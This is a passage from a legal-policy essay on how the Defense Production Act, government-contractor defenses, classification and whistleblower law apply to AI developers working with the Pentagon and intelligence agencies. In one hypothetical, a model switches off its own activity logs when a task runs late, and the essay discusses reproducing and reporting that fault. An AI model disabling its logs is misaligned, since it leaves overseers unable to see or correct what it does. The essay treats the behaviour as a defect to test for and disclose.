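Taken literally, though, the clause adds nothing, because a president cannot expand an immunity that Congress wrote, and "all immunity provided for" in the section is what the section already provides. A gardener who used Roundup for years and developed cancer in 2020 would be suing over sales and warnings that came before the order, so the company's conduct could not have resulted from complying with it.

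Claims about later sales are harder. The producer could argue that the government required it to keep making glyphosate, so an injury from glyphosate resulted indirectly from compliance. A plaintiff could answer that the order sets no quantities or deadlines and does not stop the company from printing a cancer warning on the bottle. If the company could have both obeyed the order and warned its customers, its failure to warn was its own choice.

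The order also bars the secretary from putting the "corporate viability" of any domestic producer at risk. This instruction limits what the secretary may order and does not address jury awards, though a company might cite it as evidence that the president wanted to protect the company from ruinous damages. Under a closing clause, the order creates no right enforceable in court.

A president could use the same formula for AI by finding that a frontier model is critical to national defense, telling a cabinet secretary to secure the supply, and announcing that section 707 applies. The announcement would not change the law, but it could make injured people less willing to sue or lead them to settle for less, because they would face years of argument about an immunity that the Supreme Court has never fully explained.

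### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and threatened to use the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract with Anthropic that prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Hegseth directed in a memorandum that all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days.

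Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says the government might have demanded either the existing Claude model without the contractual limits, or that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restrictions from the model itself.

The argument over the contractual limits depends on whether they are part of the product. The government could say that it wants the same model on different terms. The allocation power lets the president set the conditions on which companies supply services, which seem to include terms of use. Anthropic could reply that it sells Claude to no one without restrictions, so an unrestricted Claude would be a new product.

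That reply matters because the Act does not clearly let the government order a product that a company doesn't make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have assumed it does. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power plainly, and the Commerce Department's default rule on items a company does not supply partly supports him. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical when officials claim vast powers from vague statutes, as when it struck down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

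A less noticed part of section 707 might also help Anthropic. It forbids companies from imposing different terms on priority orders than on comparable orders, and usage limits that applied to all customers would probably comply. But Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government on this first demand. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's case was "a slam dunk."

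Forced retraining would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The DPA's definition of "services" gives the government some support, since it includes the development of critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI was relying on a general statute about court orders, while the DPA explicitly grants power to compel companies. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment protects its training choices as expression, a question courts have not settled.

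The two demands would also affect safety law differently. If the government removed only the contractual limits, the model would keep whatever refusals and safeguards Anthropic had trained into it, and a law requiring them could continue to operate. An order to retrain the model could force the company to choose between disobeying the order and breaking the safety law.

Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win any of these arguments in court, because the threat only had to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. The legal uncertainty may have helped. Refusing a valid order is a crime, so Anthropic was most likely to comply with one under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which left Anthropic isolated. Hegseth was also calling the company a supply-chain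 risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the military could not do without its product.

A company that gives in to a threat without a formal order may be unable to show that it complied with anything, and *Eastern Air Lines* is an old and uncertain basis for claiming otherwise. A developer that expects to lose might therefore ask for a written order, which would strengthen its claim to immunity and also give a court something to review.

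President Biden's use of the Act was far more modest. Executive Order 14110, which the Trump administration has since rescinded, used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report on their training activities, safety test results and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Companies remained free to decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Republicans still criticized the order as overreach.

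Biden's order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, but it does not establish that the government can control what a model will do. Rozenshtein calls the move from reporting to compulsion "an enormous escalation." The two uses of the Act would have had nearly opposite effects on oversight. Biden's order gave officials evidence about dangerous models, while Hegseth's demand would have removed a developer's own limits on how its model could be used. Neither needed a new vote in Congress, and a later president could end Biden's reporting requirement without one.

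### A model delivered before its tests are finished

In a hypothetical case, the Pentagon sends a developer a rated order for its newest model, for delivery on March 1. State law requires outside safety tests before the developer supplies the model to anyone. The tests will finish on March 20, and the state can impose a civil penalty if the developer doesn't wait.

The developer may be able to avoid the conflict by arguing that it does not yet supply this model and rejecting the order, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. It could also offer to deliver on March 20, since Commerce rules require a supplier that cannot meet a delivery date to offer the earliest date it can meet. It is unclear whether a state testing requirement counts as being unable to meet the date. A developer that never asked for the extra time would have a weaker claim to immunity, because it would be harder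 to show that the order, rather than its own preference, caused the early delivery.

If the Pentagon insists on the March 1 date, section 707 would plausibly bar the state from penalizing the developer for delivering an untested model. The developer could not have obeyed both governments, and its violation would result directly from the federal order. The state could argue that the section covers only contracts, but that would be difficult because the section uses the word "penalties". The developer would be protected even if a court later decided that the Pentagon had no power to issue the order.

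The protection should not extend to everything else the developer does with the model. An order to deliver on March 1 does not prevent the outside testers from finishing their work on March 20, so the state could seek a penalty if the developer canceled the tests. The developer would still have to report safety incidents on time, unless the government classified the information, and it would have no defense if it punished an employee for complaining about the early delivery.

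Suppose the developer moves engineers and computing power to the Pentagon's project and delivers a hospital's new scheduling system two months late. If the hospital sues for breach of contract, the developer has a strong defense under *Eastern Air Lines*, but it would have to show that the order caused the delay. If the system was already a month behind when the order arrived, the hospital could argue that the developer owes it damages for that month.

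The outcome is least certain if the model malfunctions and injures someone. The developer would argue that the order kept it from running tests that would have found the fault. These facts make the strongest case for extending section 707 to injuries, because the danger came from the government's hurry. The injured person could rely on the 1984 decision and look for evidence that the developer knew about the fault before March 1, since an order to deliver a model does not require the developer to conceal a known defect from the buyer.

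If the developer also released the untested model to the public on March 1, it would have no convincing claim to immunity for injuries to ordinary users, because the Pentagon asked for only one delivery. The public release would not be an act of compliance, even if the developer argued that it could not afford to maintain two versions or that the government's approval showed the model was safe. A court would need to see the order to draw these distinctions, so if the order were secret, the developer might get more protection than the statute gives it.

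### The expiry date and H.R. 7688

Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. Most of the powers were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap spending law moved that date to December 11. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September. The powers were therefore still in force in October, when the administration announced that it would use DPA funding to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

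As of early December, most of the government's powers under the Act are set to expire on December 11 unless Congress extends them again. They have lapsed before, most recently for several weeks in October and November 2025. The immunity does not expire with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists sections 707 and 708 among the few provisions with no end date, so a company that obeyed an order while the powers were in force should keep its protection after they expire.

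H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The bill would add a condition that the president be responding to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this as applying to all use of the priority and allocation powers. But the bill places the condition in the subsection on the general distribution of materials to civilians, so the government could argue that an order to a single AI developer needs no emergency. Even if the condition covered every use of these powers, the president would declare most of the emergencies. A one-year limit on controlling civilian distribution, with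 a possible extension of 180 days, might restrain the government more.

Other changes would narrow the president's discretion. The bill would delete the words "or appropriate" from the priority and allocation powers, limiting them to what is necessary for national defense. It would make a similar change to the information-gathering power, so a future president who wanted reports from AI developers would have to show a closer connection to the Act's purposes. The maximum fine for companies that disobeyed would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still a small sum for a frontier developer.

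The bill would require anyone challenging an action under the Act to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so a developer in California could no longer ask a local trial judge to block an order. The bill also renumbers section 707 as section 307 but does not resolve whether the immunity covers injuries. Congress could settle that question by adding one sentence.

For safety rules, the most important change may be a new power for the president to "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define "relevant." If a federal regulation required safety tests before an agency bought an AI model, the president could try to waive it. If the waiver succeeded, the developer would not need section 707, because it would have broken no rule. Agencies would have to describe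 such waivers in annual reports to Congress, but by then the military could have been using the model for months.

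## Legal immunity for companies that work for the government

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for obeying orders under the Act. AI developers that supply the Pentagon usually have only a voluntary contract, so they need another defense if a model injures someone. Judges have created defenses for products built to government specifications, acts the government authorized, and claims arising from combat. Congress has added others.

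These defenses matter most to people who cannot sue the government instead. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), members of the armed forces have been unable to sue the government over injuries connected with their service. If the contractor is protected too, an injured soldier may have nobody to sue.

### Products built to government specifications

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned inside. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that water pressure had held the escape hatch shut and that it should have opened inward. But the government's contract required a hatch that opened outward.

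In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that state law could not make a company pay for a design the government had chosen. The government itself is immune from suits over such choices, and the justices expected manufacturers to pass the cost of damages on to it through higher prices. The test, as it appears in the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), has three conditions:

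- the United States approved precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the United States about the dangers the specifications entailed.

The third condition covers only dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The Court included it because a supplier might otherwise have a reason to hide dangers it knew about. But the condition gives the supplier no reason to look for dangers, because it does not lose the defense by carelessly failing to discover one.

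A supplier generally has no protection if the government ordered a stock model, or if the specifications did not mention the feature that caused the injury. The Court gave the example of a contract for air conditioners that sets the cooling capacity but leaves the construction to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can add a safety feature that state law requires and still meet the contract.

The government must also exercise some judgment when it approves a design. *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) arose from the deaths of five Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber. The Fifth Circuit held that officials who sign a contractor's drawings without evaluating them have left the design decision to the contractor.

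Courts disagree about whether the defense covers civilian equipment. The Third Circuit has applied it to an ambulance, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits it to military equipment. A developer sued there over a model it built for the tax authorities might not be able to use the defense.

### Agent Orange

The makers of Agent Orange had less choice about their product than most contractors, since at least one was filling an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA). The military sprayed millions of gallons of the defoliant over Vietnam. It contained dioxin, a toxic by-product of manufacturing, which veterans blamed for their cancers and for birth defects in their children.

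Seven companies settled the main lawsuit for $180 million in May 1984, just before the trial was due to start. In 1987 an appeals court used an early version of the contractor defense to reject the claims of veterans who had stayed out of the settlement. Other veterans fell ill after the settlement money had run out and brought new suits, which the same court ended in 2008 under *Boyle*.

The veterans had a good argument on the first condition. The Pentagon had not asked for dioxin, so the specifications did not mention the contaminant that made the herbicide dangerous. But the court held that the military had approved the product by continuing to order it after learning about the contamination. On the third condition, it found that the government had known at least as much about the dangers as the companies had.

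The *Boyle* defense protects a company whether it competed for a contract or the government forced it to accept one.

### Acts the government authorized

*Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940) covers contractors that perform services for the government. A contractor built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders, and the work washed away part of the neighbors' land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for doing what the government ordered, as long as the government had valid authority for the project and the contractor stayed within that authority.

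The Supreme Court clarified the limits of that rule in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016). The Navy had hired a marketing company to send recruiting text messages to young people who had agreed to receive them. Jose Gomez, who was about 40 and said he had never agreed, got one and sued. The Court held that a contractor has no protection under *Yearsley* if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

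Many lawyers have called the rule "derivative sovereign immunity," according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*. The label matters because a defendant who is immune from suit can usually appeal as soon as a judge denies the immunity, and so may avoid a trial. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, the Supreme Court considered whether contractors have the same right to appeal immediately.

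Detainees at an immigration detention center that GEO runs in Aurora, Colorado, sued the company over their work there. According to Ballotpedia's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*, the trial judge found that the immigration agency had not directed or required GEO to compel labor or to limit pay to $1 a day. The judge therefore rejected the *Yearsley* defense, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

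On February 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against GEO. Justice Kagan wrote for seven justices that *Yearsley* provides "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit." A contractor that loses the argument early must therefore finish the case before it can appeal. FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* notes that the federal government supported the detainees against its own contractor.

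An AI developer may eventually win with this defense, but it may first have to hand over test results and internal messages and let its engineers be questioned, unless the government claims the state secrets privilege. A lawsuit is therefore a better source of information about a contractor's conduct than it would be if the company could pause the case to appeal.

### Claims arising from combat

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for some injuries, but not for those "arising out of the combatant activities" of its forces in wartime. The exception mentions only the government, but lower courts extended it to contractors. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Victims' families sued both the government and the companies that had built the ship's air defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit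 rejected the claims against both.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., went further in 2009, in a suit by former Abu Ghraib prisoners. It barred injury claims against service contractors that the military had integrated into its combat activities and kept under its command. The Fourth Circuit adopted the same test. Under this "battlefield preemption," a company could escape liability even if it had ignored the military's instructions.

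The Army said this happened at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. A program meant to support the local economy required the contractor Fluor to hire Afghans where possible. One of them was Ahmad Nayeb, whom the military had approved despite knowing about his past involvement with the Taliban. Base rules required Fluor to escort him everywhere except his work site and keep him in constant view. But supervisors let him check out tools he did not need for his job, which he used to build a bomb. On Veterans Day in 2016, he walked around the base undetected for almost an hour after his shift.

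Nayeb was on his way to a crowded race when Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, stopped him. Nayeb set off a bomb, which killed five people and left Hencely permanently disabled. After investigating, the Army concluded that Fluor's "complacency and its lack of reasonable supervision" was the main contributing factor. Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law, and the lower courts ruled for the company because the events had taken place in a war zone.

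On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision barred the suit, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government "directed a contractor to do the very thing" at issue. The government had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. State law may still have to give way if a suit arising from combat in effect challenges the military's own decisions.

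Justice Alito objected in his dissent that a jury could end up judging wartime policy. Fluor planned to blame the military, so its lawyers might question commanders about why they had let a former Taliban member onto the base. This is a real problem, but the government can already use the state secrets privilege to protect particular documents and testimony. It does not need a rule that also throws out cases in which the contractor disobeyed orders.

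Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes the change as replacing a categorical rule with an inquiry into what the particular contractor did. The tests that other appeals courts had used are no longer good law either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted*. If an officer uses an AI system to help choose a target and chooses badly, the developer can still argue that the suit challenges a military decision. That argument would be much weaker if the developer had skipped a test that its contract required.

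Contractors may try to recover the cost of this new risk. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that they would reconsider their contract prices, the effect that worried the justices in *Boyle*. Contractors could also ask Congress to restore the protection the courts have taken away.

In *Hencely*, the Court also confirmed that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as other private companies unless a federal statute prevents it. This less noticed passage could matter more to AI safety laws than the ruling on injuries. The Court's main example was a Second World War case in which Pennsylvania enforced its minimum milk prices against a dairy that supplied soldiers on a military base. By the same reasoning, Pentagon contracts alone do not exempt a developer from California's SB 53. The developer would need a federal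 law or instruction that conflicts with the state's requirements.

### Applying Boyle to a general-purpose model

Suppose the Air Force buys an ordinary subscription to a general-purpose model, and mechanics use it to draft repair instructions. The model leaves out a step, a plane's landing gear collapses, and a crew member is badly hurt. The developer chose the training data and decided how the model should behave, while the Air Force only bought a stock product, so the defense should fail on the first condition.

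The developer might cite the 2008 Agent Orange ruling and argue that the Air Force approved the flaw by renewing its subscription after learning that the model sometimes skipped steps. That argument could succeed if officials knew about this defect and decided to accept it. Knowing only that AI models make mistakes should not be enough, because then any renewal would end the exception for stock products.

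A custom version fits *Boyle* much better. For example, the Air Force might supply its own manuals for training and limit answers to ten lines so that mechanics can read them on a small screen. The developer warns that short answers will sometimes omit steps, and the Air Force decides to go ahead. If the ten-line limit caused the omission, the developer is in almost the same position as the helicopter manufacturer.

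But the defense would cover only that feature of the model. If the model had instead invented a setting for a bolt, the length limit would have had nothing to do with the accident. Even though the military had commissioned the product, the specifications would not have addressed the defect, just as they did not address how the air conditioner was built.

Conformity is harder to judge for a model than for a hatch. Nobody can write a specification for billions of model weights, so the contract would probably set targets for behavior, such as answering 98 percent of test questions correctly. A developer whose model passed would say that the model conformed and that the Air Force had accepted the remaining errors. The crew member could reply that the Air Force had specified a result and left the developer to decide how to achieve it, as in the contract for cooling capacity. The developer would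 also have to show that any later update met the specifications, because the model that failed may not be the one the Air Force tested.

The third condition depends on the developer's own records. If its safety team had found that the model omits steps and nobody told the Air Force, the developer should lose the defense even if the product met every specification. A developer that had never tested for the problem would be more likely to keep it, since it would have had nothing to disclose. Safety laws that require risk assessments can reduce this incentive not to test, because the company then has findings that it must pass on if it wants *Boyle*'s protection.

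*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, calls this problem "a liability gap in national defense." It warns that legal protections written for traditional weapons can shield AI companies "even for risks they should have anticipated and addressed." That is a fair criticism of the third condition, but the proposal overstates how broadly the protection applies to off-the-shelf models.

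The proposal would require documented risk assessments and independent tests before the government used AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors would have to tell the government about known risks, the limits of their testing, and significant safety or security incidents. Companies could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs, or misrepresented what their systems could do.

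These penalties would not fully close the gap. A company that carelessly failed to anticipate a danger has not concealed anything and may not have been reckless. The testing requirement would help more, since independent testers might find the danger before the model was deployed. The proposal leaves open whether injured people could sue or only the government could, and how the new liability would fit with *Boyle*. Congress would need to settle both points in legislation.

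### How Congress ended the telephone lawsuits

Congress can give contractors far more protection than judges have given them. In 1984 it replaced contractors with the United States as the defendant in lawsuits over radiation from atomic weapons tests that the contractors had helped run. Plaintiffs who had already sued the companies then lost because the government was immune. Congress protected the telephone companies even more directly in 2008.

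In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants. The next month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed *Hepting v. AT&T* on behalf of AT&T customers, who accused the company of giving the NSA access to their calls and emails. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described a secret room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic.

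The government joined the case and claimed the state secrets privilege. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss it, because officials and AT&T had said enough in public that the general subject was no longer secret. He also rejected AT&T's claim to immunity, holding that no reasonable company could have thought the surveillance the customers described was lawful. Dozens of similar suits from around the country soon came before him.

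AT&T and the government appealed, but before the appeals court ruled, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which President Bush signed in July 2008. The act required courts to dismiss a suit against a company accused of helping an intelligence agency if the attorney general certified one of several facts. One was that the company had helped with a counterterrorism program between September 11, 2001, and January 17, 2007, in response to a written request stating that the president had authorized the program and that it was lawful. Another was that the company had not given the alleged help.

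A judge had to accept the certificate if "substantial evidence" supported it, and could read the classified evidence in private. If the attorney general said that disclosure would harm national security, the judge could not reveal which ground the certificate relied on. Customers could therefore lose their case without learning whether AT&T had helped the NSA. The judge had to decide only whether the company had received the right kind of assurance, not whether the surveillance was legal.

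Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed the certificates in September 2008, and Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in December 2011, rejecting the customers' arguments that Congress had given the attorney general legislative power and denied them a fair process. On the same day, the court revived a separate suit against the government, which the statute did not protect, but that suit later failed, partly because of the state secrets privilege.

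The 2008 law also stopped states from investigating or penalizing companies for such assistance. Regulators in several states, including Maine and New Jersey, had been asking telephone companies what they had given the NSA, and Walker ended those inquiries as well.

This is the clearest American example of a certificate ending liability after the fact. The customers had persuaded a judge to let their case proceed, and the evidence had not changed. A similar law could end a state's action against an AI developer that had broken a safety rule at an intelligence agency's request. But the attorney general could not have ended liability alone, because Congress had to debate and pass the immunity. The main ground for immunity also required a written request made at the time of the program.

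### Indemnities and the SAFETY Act

With an indemnity, the injured person can still sue and win, but the government pays. Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets agencies grant contractors unusual financial relief when that would help national defense. Since 1971 agencies have been able to use it to cover losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks" that insurance does not pay for. The standard contract clause excludes losses caused by the willful misconduct or bad faith of the company's senior managers.

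A government indemnity is better for victims than immunity, because a court still hears the evidence and somebody pays the damages. But it may weaken a company's financial reason to be careful just as much. No frontier developer appears to have announced such an indemnity for an AI model, although the public rarely sees the contracts that would contain one.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits liability for anti-terrorism technology. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks because companies feared that a single failure to stop a terrorist could bankrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security offers two levels of protection. A "designation" caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance coverage the department sets and rules out punitive damages. A "certification" adds a presumption that the government contractor defense applies, even if the customer was a private business.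 A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave information to the department.

Both apply only if the secretary of homeland security determines that an act of terrorism took place. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel owner MGM argued that its security contractor's certification protected MGM too. The secretary had not made that determination, and MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court decided the question.

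Some AI products already have SAFETY Act designations, including ZeroEyes' software, which searches camera footage for guns, and a weapons scanner from Evolv. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons, so a designation is not reliable proof that a product works as advertised.

Neither product is a general-purpose model, and no frontier developer appears to have announced a designation for one. A developer might have a better chance of winning designation for a narrower tool, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. If a terrorist got past a designated filter, the developer could owe no more than the insured amount for the filter's failure. It would still have to defend against separate claims that the underlying model was dangerous.

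## How classification keeps information from overseers

Classification can keep regulators and injured people from ever learning that something went wrong. It can take effect when an engineer writes down a test result, whereas immunity protects a company once someone has sued it.

### Who can classify what

Executive Order 13526 is the basis of ordinary classification in the United States. It allows information to be classified only if disclosure could damage national security, the information falls under a listed subject, and the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. A company's notes on its own commercial model don't normally meet the last condition. The results of a test that the Pentagon paid for do, and the results of a company's own test might if an intelligence agency supplied secret material for it.

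Most people who mark a document "secret" are applying a decision that a senior official has already made and written into a guide. Agencies had more than two thousand of these guides when President Obama signed his classification order in 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Contractors use them too, so an AI developer's own employee could classify an incident report from a Pentagon project.

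The Atomic Energy Act goes further because it can cover information that private people create. It treats data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as "Restricted Data" from the moment the data exists, even if no official has decided to classify it. In 1979 the government used the Act to persuade a judge to block an article in *The Progressive*, a magazine, on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had pieced the article together from interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no appeals court ever decided whether the Constitution allows the Act to cover private work.

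Classification can affect AI developers when they test models for nuclear risks. If a tester asks for help with a warhead and the model gives correct design details, the answer could be Restricted Data even if nobody at the company has a clearance. The company might not know it had classified information, since only government experts could confirm that the answer was right.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers patent applications, including those from inventors who have never worked for the government. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who violates the order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

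The patent office counted 6,057 secrecy orders in force under the Invention Secrecy Act at the end of September 2022. Many covered inventions the government had paid for. In 1978, though, the NSA prompted an order against George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had tried to patent an encryption device. The government withdrew the order within months after protests. A developer can avoid the Act by keeping its discovery a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

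| Law | A developer's research | Its test results | Its incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | If the government commissions or controls the work | If the government commissions the test or supplies secret material | If the incident occurs in classified government work |
| Atomic Energy Act | If it produces nuclear weapons data | If the model's answers contain such data | If the report repeats such data |
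| Invention Secrecy Act | If the developer applies for a patent | Only if they are part of the application | No |

Most of what a developer learns about its own commercial model is therefore outside all three laws until the government becomes involved, which is happening more often. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June directive calling for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order behind the voluntary testing arrangement, provides for classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities, so a model's score could be a government secret even if the model is on sale to the public.

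### The 1947 memorandum

Officials have sometimes classified documents to avoid lawsuits. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American atomic program injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to find out how the body excretes it. Most of the patients did not know what they were receiving.

In a memorandum on April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed colleagues to withhold and classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." The memorandum became widely known through the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994 and which published its final report in 1995.

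The committee found that other officials shared Haywood's concerns. One, reviewing a paper on the plutonium injections, had warned that its release could lead to "a devastating lawsuit." Later in 1947, staff at the commission's Oak Ridge site complained that papers on contaminated soil and hazards to workers led to more insurance claims, and they wanted insurance specialists to check such papers before release.

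The information stayed secret for decades. The committee recommended compensating people who had been unable to pursue a grievance because officials hid information to avoid embarrassment or liability. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium, about half a century after the experiments.

Executive Order 13526 now forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and it lets people with authorized access challenge classifications they think are wrong. These rules improve on those of 1947, but the families could not have used them because they did not know the documents existed. An official with mixed motives could also follow the order by classifying an accident report that contains a real secret, while being glad to hide the negligence it describes.

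### What happens to a classified safety finding

Suppose a developer's model runs on a classified Pentagon network, and one of the company's cleared engineers reports that the model sometimes switches off its activity logs when a task is running late. The company sells the same model to hospitals and banks. The Pentagon classifies the engineer's report because it describes a secret mission.

Outside researchers can no longer read the finding, so they cannot check it or look for the same fault in other companies' models. Investors cannot take it into account when they value the company. Most members of Congress won't hear about it, because agencies normally share such material only with the committees responsible for it.

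Most of the developer's own staff lose access as well. A security clearance normally requires American citizenship, and the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* reports that more than half of the researchers at the top AI companies are foreign nationals. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, cites this as a reason to worry about spies, but it also means that classifying a fault may prevent the people best able to fix it from learning what it is.

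If a model disabled its logs during a classified task, California's SB 53 might still require the developer to report the incident, but the state's Office of Emergency Services could not receive the classified version. The developer could offer a single sentence saying that its model had disabled its logs during a task, but the Pentagon would decide whether even that revealed too much. Intelligence agencies similarly write less sensitive summaries below a "tear line" so that they can share them more widely.

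A better solution would be to reproduce the fault outside the classified network. The engineer's colleagues could give the commercial model an invented task with a tight deadline and check whether it switched off its logs again. If it did, the company would have its own finding, which would contain nothing about the mission. The Pentagon might object that the company only knew where to look because of a secret. That objection would be much weaker if the company routinely tested its models for tampering with logs.

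### Whistleblowers and the channels that remain

An engineer who wants to report a danger has few safe options if the Pentagon and the developer both prefer to keep it quiet. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers, but a state law cannot authorize anyone to disclose federal secrets. Under the Espionage Act, giving national defense information to someone who isn't entitled to it is punishable by up to ten years in prison. A separate section covers classified information about codes and ciphers. Courts have generally not let defendants argue that a disclosure served the public interest.

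Thomas Drake, a senior NSA employee, raised concerns about a wasteful surveillance program through official channels before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but their case collapsed the following year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over his use of a computer. Even a failed prosecution like this one gives other employees a strong reason to stay silent.

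An employee in the engineer's position can still use several channels lawfully:

- Employees of defense contractors can report serious wrongdoing or a danger to public safety to the Pentagon's inspector general or to Congress, and federal law forbids their employers to punish them for it. They still have to follow the rules for handling secrets.
- Employees of intelligence contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
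- Anyone with authorized access can formally challenge the classification.
- SB 53 still protects an employee who gives the state attorney general unclassified evidence of a catastrophic danger.

The channel for reporting concerns about intelligence work is poorly suited to AI safety. An urgent concern has to relate to an intelligence activity, so a fault that mainly endangers hospitals and banks might not qualify. The inspectors and committees have access to secrets but no general power to make a developer withdraw a commercial model.

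The state secrets privilege can also block lawsuits by whistleblowers who lose their jobs. The FBI fired Sibel Edmonds, a contract linguist, in 2002 after she complained about poor translations and a possible security breach. The attorney general claimed the privilege, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit in July 2004 before it could go to trial. The Justice Department's inspector general, who could read the secret files, concluded the next year that her complaints had contributed to her firing.

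### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

Secrecy can also protect the public. In 2026, unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption. If the developers had published the details, criminals and foreign governments could have used them before anyone had time to replace the vulnerable systems.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal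 the work.

The request became public on December 3 through *The New York Times*. The NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal's summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, adds that Google had paused too. Its anonymous sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

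By then the government had warned the public without explaining the discovery. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and could not share all the details, but that people should assume the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used methods. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat."

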